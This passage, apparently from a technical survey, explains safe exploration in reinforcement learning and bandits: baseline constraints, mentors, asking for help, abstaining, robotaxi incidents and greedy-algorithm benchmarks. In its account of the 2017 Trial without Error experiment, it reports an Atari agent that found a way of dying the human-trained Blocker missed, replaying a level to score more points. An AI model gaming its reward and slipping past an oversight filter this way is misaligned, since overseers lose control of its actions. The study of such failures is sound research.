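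Garcelon and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays within a cumulative limit with high probability, but they assume that every policy can eventually get from any situation to any other. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where exploration could wreck a robot or kill a patient. For those cases, some researchers would have the system ask a mentor or abstain.

A cumulative limit also allows one disastrous run if earlier runs went well. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, set a minimum expected reward for each episode, such as a robot's walk from start to finish. At each step their algorithm, StepMix, can choose at random between the baseline and a more adventurous policy, making the baseline more likely when the other policy is too uncertain. They prove that the limit adds to regret but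 doesn't multiply it. But the minimum applies to an average over these random choices, so an individual walk can still fall below it.

Other researchers measure harm separately from reward, as Moeini and colleagues did with collisions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total harm below a limit *d*. A common method subtracts the weighted harm from the reward and raises the weight while the agent exceeds the limit. This can produce a safe policy by the end of training, but the weight rises only after the agent has broken the limit.

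*MC-CPO* (2026) shows this pattern in a simulated tutoring system rewarded for engagement. When training did not enforce the teaching constraints, the system scored 0.999 and broke them in nearly every episode. When training enforced them, violations fell to near zero after an initial period and the system scored 0.600. A safe policy should earn about that much in this simulation, so the lower score does not indicate a failure to learn. A filter that blocked unsafe actions only during the final evaluation did not reduce violations during training.

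An agent can avoid most early violations if its designers can describe the danger in advance. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots given a mathematical description of their constraints stayed close to zero violations throughout training. In an air-hockey task, the method produced faster and more accurate shots. According to the paper, the faster motion may cause small violations because the model leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

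### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a prior policy, a cautious way of acting that an agent has learned from a simulator or old records. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try something new for as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the cost limit. Before each action, it checks whether

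cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy < *d*

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has used up 4. If the pessimistic estimate for a new manoeuvre is 5, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the prior policy takes over. (The formula in the paper also discounts later costs.) The test resembles the one in Conservative UCB, but it also checks whether the baseline could cope with the situation the action creates, which is the problem Garcelon and colleagues raised.

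SOOPER also learns a model of its surroundings and practises in it, where mistakes do no harm. A practice run ends as soon as the agent takes an action that would trigger the prior policy, and the agent then receives only the reward that the prior policy could be sure of getting. It therefore learns to look for ways to get more reward without triggering the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations encourages it to collect data that will widen its choices.

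Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the safety limit in every episode with high probability and that its regret is sublinear. They assume that the prior policy is safe at the start under every plausible model of the world, and that in every later situation its expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit. They also assume that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that the agent returns to a starting position after each episode. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ. This does not guarantee calibrated estimates, so the evidence for its safety in practice has to come from tests.

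In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under slightly wrong physics, then let the agents learn under the correct physics. They ran five tasks with five random seeds each. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on every task, and it performed at least as well as the rival methods wherever they also stayed within the limit.

They then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a target behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator that didn't match the car exactly. Over five separate training runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can cope with delays and imperfect models on real hardware. But the car was reset after every attempt, and the limit again applied only to expected cost. Wendl and colleagues say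 that learning without resets and enforcing stricter limits on particular states are still open problems.

### New items in a recommender system

A recommender that adds new films or songs has no records of how users respond to them, so its past data cannot show that recommending them is safe. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, studied this problem in a simulation based on a million film ratings. The existing recommender could choose from 800 films, and the researchers added 200 new ones. They simulated 500,000 past recommendations and trained new policies on them, requiring each policy to keep at least 95 per cent of the existing recommender's performance. They repeated this 30 times for each of seven existing recommenders, which ranged from worse than random to nearly optimal.

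Two standard methods recommended new films fairly often but broke the limit in many settings, partly because they overestimated films with little data. Safe OPG, a method with a safety check, never broke the limit, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the existing recommender was far worse than random choice.

The safety check explains part of this. It estimates a new policy's performance by reweighting old results, so if the policy would show a film twice as often, each past result for that film counts double. New films have no past results, so they add nothing to the estimate. If a policy gave a tenth of its recommendations to new films and otherwise stayed the same, its estimated performance would fall by 10 per cent and it would fail the check, however good the new films were. Kiyohara and colleagues also point to the penalty that Safe OPG uses in training, which favours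 past successes and does not reward anything new.

The proposed solution, DEPSUE, updates the policy a few times and carries over any safety margin from one version to the next. If the first version performs at 105 per cent of the existing recommender, the second can perform at 85 per cent and the average will still be 95. This works like the budget in conservative bandits, but applies to whole versions of the system instead of single rounds. It has the same weakness, because users of the second version may get worse recommendations as a result of the first doing well.

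In a second experiment, the system chose topic labels for documents, and 2,000 of the 10,000 labels were new. Kiyohara and colleagues also tested a simple rule that follows the existing policy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random. The table shows how many of 30 runs broke the 95 per cent limit, how performance compared with the existing policy, and what share of choices were new.

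| Method | Poor existing policy: violations | Performance | New | Near-optimal existing policy: violations | Performance | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 30 | 0.837 | 16.7% | 30 | 0.563 | 13.1% |
| Standard, with cautious estimates | 30 | 0.843 | 28.4% | 30 | 0.592 | 30.1% |
| Fixed 5 per cent rule | 0 | 0.992 | 5.0% | 0 | 0.978 | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one version | 0 | 1.094 | 9.1% | 0 | 1.038 | 1.1% |
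| DEPSUE, five versions | 0 | 1.032 | 10.8% | 2 | 0.968 | 2.4% |

Using five versions instead of one allowed more new labels but lowered performance. DEPSUE clearly beat the fixed rule when the existing policy was poor, because its improvements on known labels left room to try new ones. When the existing policy was nearly optimal, there was little to improve, and the fixed rule tried twice as many new labels as the five-version system, performed slightly better and never broke the limit. The fixed rule also needed no estimates to stay safe, because performance would have fallen by only 5 per cent even if every new label had been worthless.

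## The case for asking or abstaining when errors cannot be undone

A system that tries a few worthless labels can make up for them with better ones later, but a surgical robot cannot make up for cutting an artery. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error.

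Sublinear regret depends on the assumption that mistakes do no lasting harm. If the worst mistake loses one unit of reward and has no later effects, a learner can make a hundred such mistakes in 10,000 rounds and raise its average loss by only 0.01. If a single mistake reduces the reward by one unit in every later round, the average loss never shrinks to zero. Theorists exclude the second case in several ways. Bandit models limit how low an action's average reward can be and assume that today's action doesn't change tomorrow's situation. In reinforcement learning, many proofs return the agent to its starting position after each episode, or assume, as Garcelon and colleagues do, that it can get from any situation to any other. Other proofs compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation, so they don't count the lasting harm from earlier mistakes. After a car crashes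 into a ditch, for example, they would compare it only with what the best driver could do from the ditch.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens in a dangerous world to a learner that meets even this lenient standard. Their agent acts forever and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. It can face any world that a computer program could simulate, including one whose rules change over time. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, the reward it can expect from its current position approaches the best available from there as time goes on.

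Such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it presses a red button ten times and then never again. In some other computable world, the agent's experience would be identical, but an eleventh press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell that world from its own, so it would never make the eleventh press there either and would always fall short of the best available reward, which contradicts the guarantee. It must therefore press the button infinitely often if it has infinitely many opportunities. The same argument applies to any computable course of action of fixed length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

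If each press has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *k* presses is at most 0.99^*k*, which is below 1 per cent after 500 presses and keeps falling towards zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. They call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost much of their normal capacity to act.

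The proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. For one of them, which uses Thompson sampling, the gap shrinks only on average and the conclusion is slightly weaker.

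The theorem doesn't imply that a hospital's dosing system must eventually poison someone. The proof doesn't apply to a system that assumes fixed average rewards, because that assumption rules out worlds in which the eleventh press has a very different result from the first ten. The theorem also doesn't specify when a disaster would happen, and a system that runs for five years may be retired long before then. Inaccessibility can even be desirable if engineers create it on purpose. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself.

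Simpler learners face a milder version of the same pressure. Under the Lai–Robbins minimum, a learner had to try the inferior action about 106 times in 10,000 rounds, and that number grows with more rounds. If each trial carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreparable error, the chance of at least one such error in 106 trials would be about 10 per cent. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for sublinear regret were already known to fall into traps in environments that contain them. Their own result goes further because it applies to asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

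An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a second action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that the date never comes. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10 per cent per step, trying the second action once early on raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. But if a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the date will never come rises to 102 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. An agent that maximises expected reward then stops trying the second action, even though it may miss later rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave some possibilities untested, as one of them did when he wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height.

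### Heaven or Hell

Giving up the guarantee doesn't make it clear which risks to avoid. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions that it can't tell apart in advance. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent would try both and keep to the better one, but here the first choice is final. If a coin toss decides which action is which, every algorithm, greedy or exploring, ends up in Hell half the time.

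The agent cannot solve this problem from its own experience alone, so it must get the missing knowledge from outside. The safe-exploration methods get it from a baseline policy or a few actions already known to be safe. Alternatively, a mentor can supply it on request, or the designers can give the agent a harmless way to decline to act.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. When Mentee explores, the mentor chooses the action and Mentee learns from the result. Otherwise, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward given its current beliefs. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the world and the mentor's habits by doing so.

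In the long run, the probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero, and Mentee's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's. The probability falls to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it always expected to learn at least some fixed amount, it would keep handing over and eventually learn more than there was to learn. Once the mentor has nothing more to teach, Mentee can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would switch if its own policy earned less.

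Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee in one respect, because few human mentors know where all the dangers are.

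The mentor makes only exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalises badly and mistakes a fatal action for the best one.

### When questions can become rare

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that has to avoid fatal mistakes in all its actions, exploratory or not. In the model, the reward in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the rewards is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes these probabilities. In each round it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

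A low average risk isn't enough when errors cannot be undone. A risk of one in 10,000 per round gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that no algorithm can achieve both in general. For example, suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent will face a million cases but can ask only 1,000 questions. Suppose also that the range is divided into 30,000 sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section doesn't help with the others. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 60,000 in the middle. The agent can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections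 and has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong half the time on average. These risks add up to a 98 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the mentor runs no risk. With more rounds and suitably chosen sections, the chance approaches 100 per cent for any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

This happens even though the example satisfies an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which says that advice for one case is nearly as good in a similar case. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in case *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe there, then

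|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′)

for some constant *L*. The agent fails because the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from so few answers.

If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary problems, total regret and the rate of questions can both fall to zero (Theorem 5.2). The algorithm behind this result keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following, and lowers the weight of those that conflict with the mentor's answers. In each round, the agent uses the list to pick an action. It takes that action if the case is close to an earlier one in which the mentor chose it, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving the list.

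The list keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one cheap. In the improved 2025 version, when one number describes each case, the agent makes about *T*^(1/4) mistakes in *T* rounds, and each adds at most about 1/√*T* to the chance of catastrophe. Over a million rounds, that means about 32 mistakes, each adding at most one in 1,000, for a total of about 3 per cent. The agent would ask about 32,000 questions. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

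The 2025 paper also covers agents whose actions change what happens next and who never get a reset. It measures the agent's regret against a mentor who starts from the same position, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, regret grows in every later round. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's total added risk is small in the earlier model, its regret in the new one is at most about *T* times that risk. This is because the added risk limits how far the agent can drift from the situations the mentor would have reached, and the agent loses at most one unit for each round in a worse situation. With an added risk of about *T*^(−1/4), regret grows like *T*^(3/4), which is sublinear.

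The number of questions rises steeply when each case takes more numbers to describe, because the agent needs answers from all over a larger space. With *n* numbers and *T* rounds, the bound on questions grows like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For ten numbers and a million rounds, that is over 500,000 questions, and the bound on the added risk is above 50 per cent. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how far each case is from earlier ones, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

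### Human intervention in 2017

An early experiment showed how much work a mentor might have to do. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch a learning agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every action that would have led to a catastrophe. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

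Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing catastrophes with large penalties instead of blocking them, but those agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophes were and had to cause more to relearn this.

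An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed because the agent's exploration found a way to die that the Blocker didn't stop. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay part of the first level and score more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker probably missed this because that position looked unlike the others. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

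Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

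These figures apply to the slow learners of 2017, and Saunders and colleagues listed several ways to reduce them, such as calling the person only when the agent approaches danger. However, a careful agent will still give the Blocker few examples of what it has to stop. The method also works only if a person can recognise the danger in time. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous series of actions may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never take them, but would also fail to recognise the danger when an agent started on them. Mentee avoids this problem during exploration by letting the mentor choose the actions.

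### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers a system that has nobody to ask. For each new case, the system can commit, which means following a trained policy that works well in familiar cases, or abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Liaw and Plaut limit how fast rewards can fall as cases become less familiar, whereas baseline constraints limit how much a trial can lose. They represent each case as a point in space and measure how unfamiliar it is by its distance from the origin, where committing is known to help.

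Their Theorem 4.1 shows why caution has to start with the first action. Suppose that one case in 10 lies beyond a distance of 10, one in 100 beyond 100, one in 1,000 beyond 1,000, and so on. Each tenfold step adds the same amount to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − *L* × distance, a system that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Its expected regret is also infinite if it commits with some fixed probability, or if it abstains for a fixed number of rounds before committing.

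Ordinary bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action. But the theorem does not depend on why the system commits. A greedy system also commits in the first round if its initial estimates favour the trained policy, even if nobody intended an experiment. The over-optimistic hospital could correct its mistake by acting on it, but that correction comes too late when one action can do irreparable harm.

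Regret can be infinite only if the distribution of cases is extreme. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from one commitment is also finite, though it may still be too large for anyone to accept.

Abstaining can also lead to large losses, because it doesn't reveal what would have happened if the system had committed. Theorem 4.2 considers *T* rounds in which every case lies at distance *T*. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 1 − *LT* in another. With *L* at 1 and 1,000 rounds, a single commitment in the bad world loses 999 units, while never committing in the good world loses 1,000. Since abstaining never reveals which world the system is in, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both.

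Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore learns only near the cases it already knows. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln *T*, which is about 14 for a million rounds, and divides the region into small cubes. It then handles each case as follows:

1. If the case is outside the trusted region, the system abstains.
2. If the case falls in a cube where results have already shown that committing is harmful, the system abstains.
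3. Otherwise it commits and adds the result to that cube's average.

A cube counts as harmful when its average is still negative after the algorithm adds a margin for chance and another for differences between cases within the cube. Until then the system keeps committing there. The method therefore allows harmful trial actions but limits how bad they can be, because rewards can fall only so far within the region. The region's radius grows with *T* because a longer run has more time to make up a given loss. In the model, an error is therefore irreparable only relative to the length of the run, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, whereas a patient's death is irreparable however many patients come later.

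They prove in Theorem 5.2 that if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of the order of

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) · (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* · (share of cases beyond distance ln *T*)

where *n* is the number of numbers that describe a case. The first part comes from learning inside the region, and the second from abstaining outside it. If cases beyond distance *r* make up a share of 1/*r*, the system abstains from about 7 per cent of a million cases because they are too unfamiliar. Some of the people concerned might have benefited if it had committed. Their loss is lasting harm, since the system never collects the data that would show it.

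The guarantee weakens quickly as *n* grows. Leaving out the logarithms, halving the average loss inside the region takes 8 times as many rounds when *n* is 1 and 4,096 times as many when *n* is 10. Including the logarithms raises both figures. A system that always abstains loses at most one unit per round. If every hidden constant were 1, the first part of the bound would fall below that level after about 24 million rounds for *n* = 1 and about 10^390 rounds for *n* = 10. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a patient record with ten entries. The algorithm must also be given *L* and the noise level in advance. Liaw and Plaut suggest that sharing results between neighbouring cubes, and enlarging the region once nearby cubes prove safe, could speed up learning.

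### When help is slow or stopping does harm

Self-driving taxis already combine abstaining with asking. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that these cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, which added to the congestion.

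The theorems about mentors bound how many questions an agent asks over its lifetime, but they don't cover a thousand cars asking at once. Cars in the same city are likely to find the same situation unfamiliar, so demand for help peaks when staff are busiest. Waymo had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. It responded to this problem by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

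The outage also showed that stopping can cause harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. Liaw and Plaut's model gives abstaining a reward of zero in every case, which suits a medical system that can hand the patient back to a doctor but not a car in the middle of a junction. If stopping can also cause irreparable harm, the system faces the Heaven or Hell problem again and needs some other source of knowledge.

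Mentors also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car, which had been right to stop, followed that advice and drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

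Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, so it doesn't ensure the agent is safe unless the mentor is. A mentor with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round would almost certainly cause one within a million rounds, and an agent could match that record without being safe. They suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a specified kind of catastrophic event first occurs. Its safety guarantees also depend on the mentors never causing such an event themselves.

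A system could instead learn when its adviser tends to be wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns to correct an expert's answers before acting on them, and proves that its regret grows only about as fast as √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. This could help with an adviser who often misreads the same kind of scene. But the proof assumes a limit on the loss in any one round, so the system can tolerate the mistakes it makes while learning which answers to correct.

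## Whether real contexts vary enough, and whether a system can tell

A system needs neither a mentor nor deliberate trials if ordinary differences between its users keep correcting its mistakes. The proofs show which kinds of variety are enough, but not whether a particular hospital or website has them. To investigate this, researchers have run greedy learners on real data and designed tests that a greedy learner can apply to itself.

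### A contest on 524 datasets

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021) compared the greedy algorithm with exploring ones on 524 public datasets. The datasets were built for classification, so each example has a description and a correct label. The researchers treated the description as the context and the possible labels as the actions. If each medical record in a dataset has one of three diagnoses, for example, the learner picks a diagnosis for each patient and finds out only whether it was right. After a wrong choice, it doesn't learn which of the other two was correct.

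In 516 of the datasets each example has one right label, and in 5 it can have several. In the other 3, penalties vary with the size of the mistake, so filing a news article under a closely related topic is penalized less than filing it under a distant one. Because the researchers know all the labels, they can score every algorithm exactly, which they couldn't do with the records of a working hospital.

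All the learners used linear models and updated them after each example. Their score was the average loss over the whole run, including mistakes made while learning. The four main alternatives to the greedy algorithm were epsilon-greedy; RegCB, a UCB method; Cover-NU, which trains several policies to choose different actions and then selects among their choices; and bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling by training several policies on random resamples of the data.

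For each rival, the table shows the number of datasets on which the greedy algorithm did significantly better, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. "Held-out" datasets are those the researchers did not use to choose each method's default settings.

| Datasets and settings | RegCB | Cover-NU | Bagging | Epsilon-greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 322 held-out, costs coded −1 and 0 | −9 | +11 | +48 | +53 |
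| 322 held-out, costs coded 0 and 1 | −62 | −17 | +38 | +51 |
| All 521 without graded costs, coded −1 and 0, each method tuned to each dataset | −32 | −88 | −21 | +59 |
| 43 held-out with at least 10,000 examples | −3 | +16 | +10 | +34 |
| 133 held-out that are easy to classify | +1 | +24 | +40 | +35 |
| 41 held-out with at least 10,000 features | −5 | −6 | +7 | 0 |

Most comparisons ended without a clear winner. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) lists wins and losses separately for 324 held-out datasets. The greedy algorithm beat RegCB on 8 and lost on 16, with no significant difference on the other 300. It had 41 wins and 33 losses against Cover-NU, and 59 wins and 6 losses against epsilon-greedy. Bastani and colleagues cite the study as strong support for their theory and write that the greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of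 bandit algorithms on more than 400 datasets. The significance tests support the weaker claim that it seldom did clearly worse than any one of the other algorithms.

Even that claim needs some care, because a large difference between methods can go undetected in a small dataset. About seven in ten of the single-label datasets in the 2018 version had no more than 1,000 examples. With 100 examples and error rates of around 30 per cent, two methods have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the result counts as a win, and a difference of that size would matter a great deal to patients.

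### How much the settings matter

How the researchers coded costs changed the result considerably. In one version, a right choice costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1; in the other, a right choice costs −1 and a wrong one costs 0. The models start by predicting 0 for everything, so they treat an untried action as right under the first coding and wrong under the second. The greedy algorithm did significantly better with the second coding on 132 datasets and significantly worse on only 42, even though the first coding makes it try every action early on. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because most early choices are wrong, which makes failure a good initial guess. They warn that starting from this guess can hurt the greedy algorithm on some problems.

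When the researchers chose the best settings for each method on each dataset, Cover-NU moved well ahead. They could choose from 18 combinations for Cover-NU but could adjust only the learning rate for the greedy algorithm. A hospital can't treat the same patients 18 times to find the best combination, so the results with fixed settings are closer to practice. Even those results somewhat overstate how well all the methods would perform, because the researchers still used the best learning rate for each dataset.

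The greedy algorithm did best on large datasets and on those where an ordinary classifier makes few mistakes. It did less well on datasets with very many features, and it could fail to find a good policy when there were few examples. On some datasets with five or more actions, Cover-NU did far better than the greedy algorithm. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the linear model fitted these problems badly.

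They suggest that varied contexts may be one reason the greedy algorithm did well, but they didn't measure how much the contexts varied. They also note that random tie-breaking and the noise from updating a model one example at a time may have provided some exploration. The contest is therefore good evidence that greedy learning often works on problems of this kind, but much weaker evidence that covariate diversity is common.

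### What the datasets leave out

Bietti and colleagues shuffled each dataset, so the last examples resemble the first. They call this a key limitation because the data in many real applications change over time. Their set-up also leaves out delayed results and changes in the available actions, such as new drugs or discontinued products.

The examples also do not change in response to the learner's choices. Bastani and colleagues observe that an unsuitable advertisement may permanently lose a company a customer. If a greedy recommender drives away the readers it misjudges, the remaining readers will be mostly those it already serves well, and it will lose the variety that could have corrected its errors.

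In nearly all the datasets, every wrong label counts equally, so a missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm. A method could therefore score best by making fewer but much worse mistakes.

Some mistakes are also easier to notice in classification than in a hospital. About three-quarters of the single-label datasets in the 2018 version had two labels, one of which is right for each example. If the learner keeps choosing the worse label for some group of examples, it must be wrong at least half the time on that group. A hospital could give a treatment that works for 70 per cent of patients when another would work for 90 per cent, and see no sign of a problem in its results.

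### Greedy-First

Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm checks as it goes whether the contexts vary enough. It works as follows:

1. For the first *t*₀ cases, the algorithm acts greedily.
2. After each later case, it computes the smallest eigenvalue of every action's data matrix.
3. If the smallest eigenvalue for any action is below λ₀*t*/4 after *t* cases, it switches permanently to an algorithm with forced exploration.

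In the earlier example with a constant term, treatment 1 went only to the +1 patients, whose records are all (1, 1). After *t* patients, treatment 1 has about *t*/2 such records, and its data matrix has eigenvalues of *t* and 0. Since 0 is below any positive threshold, Greedy-First would start exploring.

The threshold comes from the proof that covariate diversity leads to logarithmic regret. That proof uses diversity only to show that each action's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀*t*/4. If the algorithm observes that this holds, the rest of the proof works for any number of actions, whether or not the contexts are diverse. If an eigenvalue falls below the threshold, the system switches to the exploring algorithm, which also guarantees logarithmic regret. Under the exploring algorithm's usual assumptions, total regret is therefore at most a constant times log *T*, plus the regret from the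 first *t*₀ cases.

Bastani and colleagues also limit the risk of exploring needlessly. With two actions and contexts that satisfy covariate diversity for the chosen λ₀, the probability of ever switching is at most

(2*d*/*C*₁) · e^(−*C*₁*t*₀), where *C*₁ = λ₀/(40*x*_max²)

A longer greedy start makes a false alarm less likely but leaves the system unchecked for longer. For records of ten numbers, with *x*_max at 1 and λ₀ at its maximum of 1/20, keeping this bound below 5 per cent requires a *t*₀ of about 10,000 patients. A much shorter start may be enough in practice, because the bound is very conservative.

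### Choosing the threshold

The algorithm needs a value for λ₀, which depends on the unknown distribution of contexts. If the value is too high, the system explores unnecessarily. If it is too low, the system can pass the test with data that hardly vary in some direction, and the constant in the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/λ₀².

Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating λ₀ from the data. The system runs greedily for *t*₀ cases, finds the smallest eigenvalue across all actions, and divides it by 2*t*₀. If the result is zero, the system starts exploring at once. Otherwise it uses the result as λ₀. They advise making *t*₀ much larger than the number of actions times the number of entries in a record.

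This estimate comes from the same greedy behaviour that the test is supposed to check. If one treatment went to only a few similar patients at the start, λ₀ will be small and the later test will be lenient. In effect, the rule requires the smallest eigenvalue to keep growing at no less than one-eighth of the weakest action's average rate during the first *t*₀ cases. The test can detect a decline in variety since the start, but it is poor at detecting that there was too little to begin with.

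When a treatment is best for nobody, any algorithm must give it to a shrinking share of patients to keep regret logarithmic, so the treatment's smallest eigenvalue can't keep growing in proportion to time. Greedy-First will therefore always switch eventually, even if the system was right to drop the treatment. The test detects missing data, but it can't distinguish a treatment dropped by mistake from one dropped for good reason. Bastani and colleagues see some practical value in this, because the test identifies the neglected treatment and a person can then decide whether to explore or abandon it.

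### Results on simulated and medical data

In their main simulations, Bastani and colleagues created 1,000 problems for each of four scenarios, with two actions and 10,000 rounds. In two scenarios the contexts satisfied covariate diversity. In both, Greedy-First never switched, and it tied with the purely greedy algorithm for the lowest regret.

The other two scenarios added a constant term, so the diversity condition failed. They differed in how the researchers drew the true weights and in whether they gave the rival algorithms correct information about those weights. The greedy algorithm had linear regret on average, while Greedy-First did better than all its rivals. It switched to exploring in 69 of the 1,000 runs in one scenario and 139 in the other. In roughly nine runs out of ten, then, Greedy-First passed its own test and avoided the trials that an always-exploring algorithm would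 have run, although the theorem for varied contexts didn't apply.

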